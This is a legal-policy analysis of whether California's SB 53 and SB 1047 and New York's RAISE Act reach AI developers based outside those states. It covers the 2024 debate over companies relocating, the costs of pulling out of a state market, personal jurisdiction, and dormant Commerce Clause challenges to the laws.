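The Texas lab is the easy case because its subscribers give both states jurisdiction in their courts and something to collect from. Its only good argument is that SB 53's framework duty doesn't extend to Texas, but winning that argument would help the lab little because New York requires nearly the same document.

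A British lab could rent chips in an upstate New York data center, run them from London and sell only in Europe. Its model would still be developed partly in New York, so the RAISE Act would require a transparency report when the lab releases the model in Europe, because that duty applies to deploying a covered model anywhere. The lab should also register before it starts training, since it becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a large enough run. A New York court could hear a case against the lab, since the claim would arise from work the lab chose to do there.

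A company that only posts weights is still deploying its model, because the definition includes making a model available for copying. If people in Brooklyn and Oakland can download it, part of that deployment is probably in each state. The main obstacle is jurisdiction, and *Pavlovich* is a serious problem for California. New York might have a slightly stronger case if the weights are on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City and the developer would have an account with it, but it is doubtful that an account alone would be enough. Selling a paid version of the same model to customers in either state would change the answer on jurisdiction.

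In the cloud case, the outcome depends on how the cloud company got the model. If it downloaded free weights without asking, the model is operating in New York and the act applies to it, but the developer has done nothing there except publish the weights. A court can't base jurisdiction over the developer on a third party's decision. If the developer licensed the model to the cloud company for use in New York, the developer deployed it there, must register, and can probably be sued over it. Either way, the cloud company has no duties under the act because it didn't train the model.

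Blocking New York users protects a developer from the RAISE Act better than the act's wording suggests. Section 1425 doesn't require the developer to know where its model is operating, so on a literal reading, one person in Queens who gets around the block with a virtual private network could bring the model under the act. A court would be reluctant to accept that reading, and it would probably lack jurisdiction anyway, since the developer had tried to avoid the state. The block has to cover business customers, though. If a software company in Chicago builds a product on the model and sells it in Brooklyn, the model is probably operating in New York even though the developer has no customers there.

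## Could a developer avoid the rules by leaving California?

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would push AI companies out of California. They reasoned that the bill bound only Californian developers, so a developer could end its obligations by moving, and many would. That argument fails if the bill also covered developers elsewhere who sell to Californians, because a lab in Austin would have had the same duties as one in San Francisco.

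### The 2024 letters

Y Combinator, a San Francisco startup accelerator, made the argument most directly in its letter opposing the bill: "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written." It predicted a "massive incentive" to move AI work elsewhere. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this false on 1 July. He wrote that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work."

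Wiener also argued that people had predicted an exodus whenever California regulated technology, and the industry had stayed. This argument concerns whether companies would want to leave, and it could be right even if leaving did end their duties.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that then had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, answered on 2 August. a16z (2024) pointed out that the bill's coverage didn't depend on a developer doing business in California, dealing with Californians or having any other contact with the state. When a statute doesn't say whether it covers conduct outside the state, California courts presume that it doesn't, so the firm argued that developers could avoid the bill by leaving. The firm cited, among other authorities, *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), in which a state appeals court refused to apply California labor law to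 a nonresident's work in other states, even though the employee sometimes worked in California.

OpenAI (2024) argued on 21 August that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the idea of companies fleeing a "tired argument" and repeated that the bill would apply to businesses offering services to Californians. If he was right about the bill's reach, this was also a good answer to OpenAI, because an engineer who moved to a Texas lab would usually work under the same rules.

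### Who was right about SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz was right about the text. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed almost four weeks after the firm's letter and still did not require a developer to have any link to California. It did not include Wiener's "doing business" test. It defined a developer as any person who performed the initial training of a covered model, and a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental organization. The words "in the state" appear only in the definition of critical infrastructure, which concerns where the damage occurs.

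But the firm's conclusion doesn't follow, because the presumption protects conduct outside California and a sale to someone in Los Angeles happens in California. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. A lab that moved to Austin would have had a decent argument against the training duties, but a poor one against the release duties for as long as it sold to Californians.

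A court couldn't sensibly have applied the bill literally, either. It also regulated operators of large computing clusters, again without mentioning location, so as written it would have required the operator of a data center in Norway to check whether a Norwegian customer planned to train a covered model. A court would have had to add some limit, and "doing business in California" was a reasonable candidate. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

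### The privacy-law comparison

Wiener's comparison to the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 fairly described what he wanted SB 1047 to do, but it was wrong about the bill's text, which lacked the privacy act's "does business" wording. The privacy act defines a "business" as a for-profit company that, among other things, "does business in the State of California" and passes one of several size tests. It protects only California residents and does not cover commercial conduct that takes place wholly outside the state. An Ohio clothing retailer with $100 million in sales has to follow the act if it sells to Californians, but only when handling their data.

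The "doing business" test also applies to the company, whereas New York's applies to the model. On Wiener's reading, Seattle-based Amazon would have had to comply with SB 1047 even for a model it never offered to anyone in California, because it sells groceries there.

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also doesn't say that a developer must do business in the state, even though Wiener wrote it after Andreessen Horowitz had spelled out the problem. His 2024 letters would do little to fill this gap because they concern a different bill, and California courts give little weight to one legislator's account of what a statute means, even when that legislator wrote the statute.

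The omission matters less under SB 53 than it did under SB 1047. Much of SB 1047 regulated what a developer did before training, all of which could happen in Texas. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and a developer that moves to Texas would still be deploying to its customers in California.

### Moving away and pulling out

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, opposed SB 1047 in a letter of 7 August 2024, warning that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (Lofgren, 2024). Incorporating elsewhere would achieve almost nothing, since many companies that work in California are already Delaware corporations. Keeping a model out of California is more serious, and Lofgren had a real example, since Meta had just decided not to release an advanced multimodal model, one that handles images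 as well as text, in the European Union.

Wiener replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that a developer could avoid the bill only by doing no business in the state. On that reading, a developer could not have avoided the bill just by withholding one model from California.

The table applies the two 2024 readings to SB 53, using the example of a large San Francisco lab considering a move out of California. The last column is a prediction, because no court has decided the question.

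| What the lab does | Andreessen Horowitz's reading | Wiener's reading | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Texas and keeps selling its models to Californians | Free of the law | Still bound | Still bound when it releases a model, and probably by the framework duty |
| Stays, but stops selling to Californians | Still bound | Still bound | Still bound, because it builds and uses its models in the state |
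| Moves, and sells Californians only unrelated products | Free of the law | Still bound | Probably free |
| Moves and ends all business in California | Free of the law | Free of the law | Probably free |

Stopping sales in California does little for a lab that stays there, because both laws require a developer's framework to cover models it uses only internally (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A San Francisco lab with no staff in New York could therefore avoid the RAISE Act by no longer offering its models there, but to avoid SB 53 it would have to both stop offering them in California and move its researchers out of the state.

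A group of House Democrats repeated Lofgren's warning in a later letter to Newsom, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, replied. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi argued that abandoning the world's fifth-largest economy would not be a sensible business decision when complying would cost relatively little.

Market size alone doesn't determine whether a developer will stay. The European Union's economy is more than four times as large as California's, yet Meta withheld a model there, and so did Apple with some AI features, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out. But Apple was worried that a European competition law could force it to change how its products worked with other companies' products, and it released the features there in 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, mostly require documents, which a developer can write without redesigning anything.

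California accounts for about 14 percent of the US economy. If a lab had $500 million in annual revenue, all from the US and spread across states in proportion to their economies, it would lose about $70 million a year by leaving the California market. That is 70 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. Leaving would make sense only if the lab expected the law to become much stricter or objected to it for reasons other than money.

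### The same dispute in New York

Few of the largest labs have their headquarters in New York, and the RAISE Act's scope clause plainly covers models deployed there from elsewhere. Opponents therefore talked mostly about developers withdrawing from the state. In a letter that R Street posted as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, an industry coalition including the Chamber of Progress warned that companies might hesitate to deploy advanced AI in New York. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, predicted that providers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them.

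Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, told TechCrunch in June 2025 that companies had no economic reason to keep their models out of New York, though he allowed for some political pettiness. That August, he and the other sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) that the case against the act was absurd because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had voluntarily accepted the EU's code of practice for AI. "Absurd" is too strong, because the code helps companies comply with a European law that binds them anyway, so signing it is less voluntary than it sounds. Signing does show that these companies will do similar paperwork rather than give up a large market.

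Both sides were arguing about a harsher bill than the one New York enacted. The 2025 version carried penalties of up to $30 million, according to The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*. The maximum in the final text is a tenth of that. The 2025 version also required safeguards against unreasonable risk, which were open-source developers' main worry because they can't control what others do with their models. The final act requires developers to describe their safeguards, but not to meet a state standard.

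### Have companies left?

SB 1047 never took effect, so its opponents' prediction was never tested. The available evidence suggests that the biggest labs are staying in California under SB 53. Three weeks after Newsom signed the law, Tran (2025) wrote in *Governing Frontier AI* that most frontier AI companies had their headquarters in California. OpenAI and Anthropic were still in San Francisco in November 2026, when New York opened its registration portal. By then, OpenAI had asked California to make SB 53 stricter, which suggests that it wasn't planning to leave to avoid the law.

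This evidence covers two famous companies and would miss smaller decisions, which a lab might make without giving a reason, such as putting its next office in Texas or launching a product late in one state. Even a public move can be hard to interpret. Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 letter cited HP, Tesla and Apple as companies that had sought refuge from California, but none of the three was responding to an AI law. Apple had only announced plans for a campus in North Carolina, and the news story behind the HP example described a move to Houston to save costs and recruit staff.

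It is too early to know whether developers will withdraw models from New York, because they have little reason to do so before the RAISE Act's duties begin in January.

### The constitutional objection

Wiener's answer to the relocation argument relies on the law applying to developers wherever they are based. Such a law regulates companies in the other 49 states, and the further it reaches, the easier it is to challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law.

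Andreessen Horowitz argued in the same letter both that SB 1047 did not apply outside California and that it unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. A lawyer can make both arguments in the alternative, but each weakens the other, because a lab in Texas would have much less reason to object to a bill that didn't apply to it.

The easiest way to win a case of this kind is to show that a law discriminates against out-of-state companies, and these laws mostly don't. SB 53 treats a lab in Austin the same as one in San Francisco. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, says in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that the core of the federal government's argument requires laws that favor in-state companies over outsiders. New York's exemption for its own colleges could be challenged as discriminatory, but a court could strike it out and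 leave the rest of the act in place.

A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a court first asks whether the law serves a legitimate local purpose and affects interstate commerce only incidentally. If so, the court upholds the law unless the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its existing plant just over the California line. The grower would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor.

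*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such claims harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so pork producers argued that the state was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that practical effects in other states make a law almost automatically invalid.

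The justices split over *Pike*, however. Four thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden. Four others, led by Chief Justice Roberts, thought they had and would have let the case continue. Justice Barrett agreed with Roberts about the burden but voted for California because she thought judges couldn't weigh it against the humane treatment of pigs. Five justices in 2023 therefore accepted that compliance costs can be a substantial burden, but a challenger would still have to persuade a court to weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

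The fullest case against the AI laws comes from Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz. Pork producers had choices, they argue: change every farm, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. A developer can't write a safety framework for one state only, can't keep an open-weight model out of New York, and can't pass the cost on to customers who pay nothing. They also doubt that paperwork makes anyone safer. (Their point about New York sits awkwardly beside the AI Alliance's prediction. If forbidding New Yorkers to use a model gives its developer no legal protection, the developer has little reason to do it.)

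They are right that a framework can't be divided up by state, but the cost of one still looks small. Roberts cited a 9.2 percent increase in production costs for pork producers. For an AI developer just above the $500 million revenue line, even $5 million a year on lawyers and compliance staff would be about 1 percent of revenue. Most of the startups that Perault and Ramaswamy want to protect fall below the compute threshold and have no duties. California and New York would argue that their laws help prevent attacks that kill more than 50 people. A judge who couldn't weigh the comfort of pigs against producers' costs would probably not want to weigh the prevention of such attacks against compliance costs. A *Pike* challenge to either law would probably fail.

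A developer with no real connection to the state would have a much better case. *Ross* left room to challenge laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, used a similar idea to strike down a Minnesota law controlling drug manufacturers' prices on sales to wholesalers outside Minnesota. But SB 53 regulates conduct generally, without separating in-state from out-of-state conduct, and the American Innovators Network's industry memo *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) concedes that the position is less clear for such laws.

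An even closer precedent is *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), from the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. The court struck down the part of a California law that required sellers living in the state to pay artists a royalty even on sales made elsewhere. *Ross* may have weakened that ruling, but a San Francisco lab that released a model only in Europe could still cite it to argue that it doesn't have to publish a California transparency report.

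California's best defense is to accept that SB 53 covers only developers that build, use or sell models in the state. The law doesn't state this limit, but courts prefer readings that avoid constitutional doubt, so a judge concerned about the omission could read the limit in. The developer would then have a connection to California, and *Ross* suggests that the state may set conditions on what people sell there, even if meeting them requires changes in Iowa or Austin. New York's law is less vulnerable on this point because the legislature wrote the limit into the text. It is most open to challenge when someone else brings a model into the state against the developer's wishes.

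### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. LawAI notes that the order names the dormant Commerce Clause as one ground for these suits. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026, according to *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay. The essay considers the order inconsistent with how the doctrine has developed. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, state laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them, so the order alone does not change a developer's duty to comply.

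Private companies regularly bring dormant Commerce Clause cases, but Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* questions whether the Justice Department can. A developer could avoid that problem by suing. A developer outside California that sells nothing there would have the best argument on the merits, but it might struggle to show that the state was likely to enforce SB 53 against it. Without a real threat of enforcement, a federal court would dismiss the case.

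xAI has sued over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block that law, and in July 2026 the state asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal could affect how much California may force AI companies to publish, but it is a poor test of SB 53's reach because the training-data law expressly applies to systems made available to Californians.
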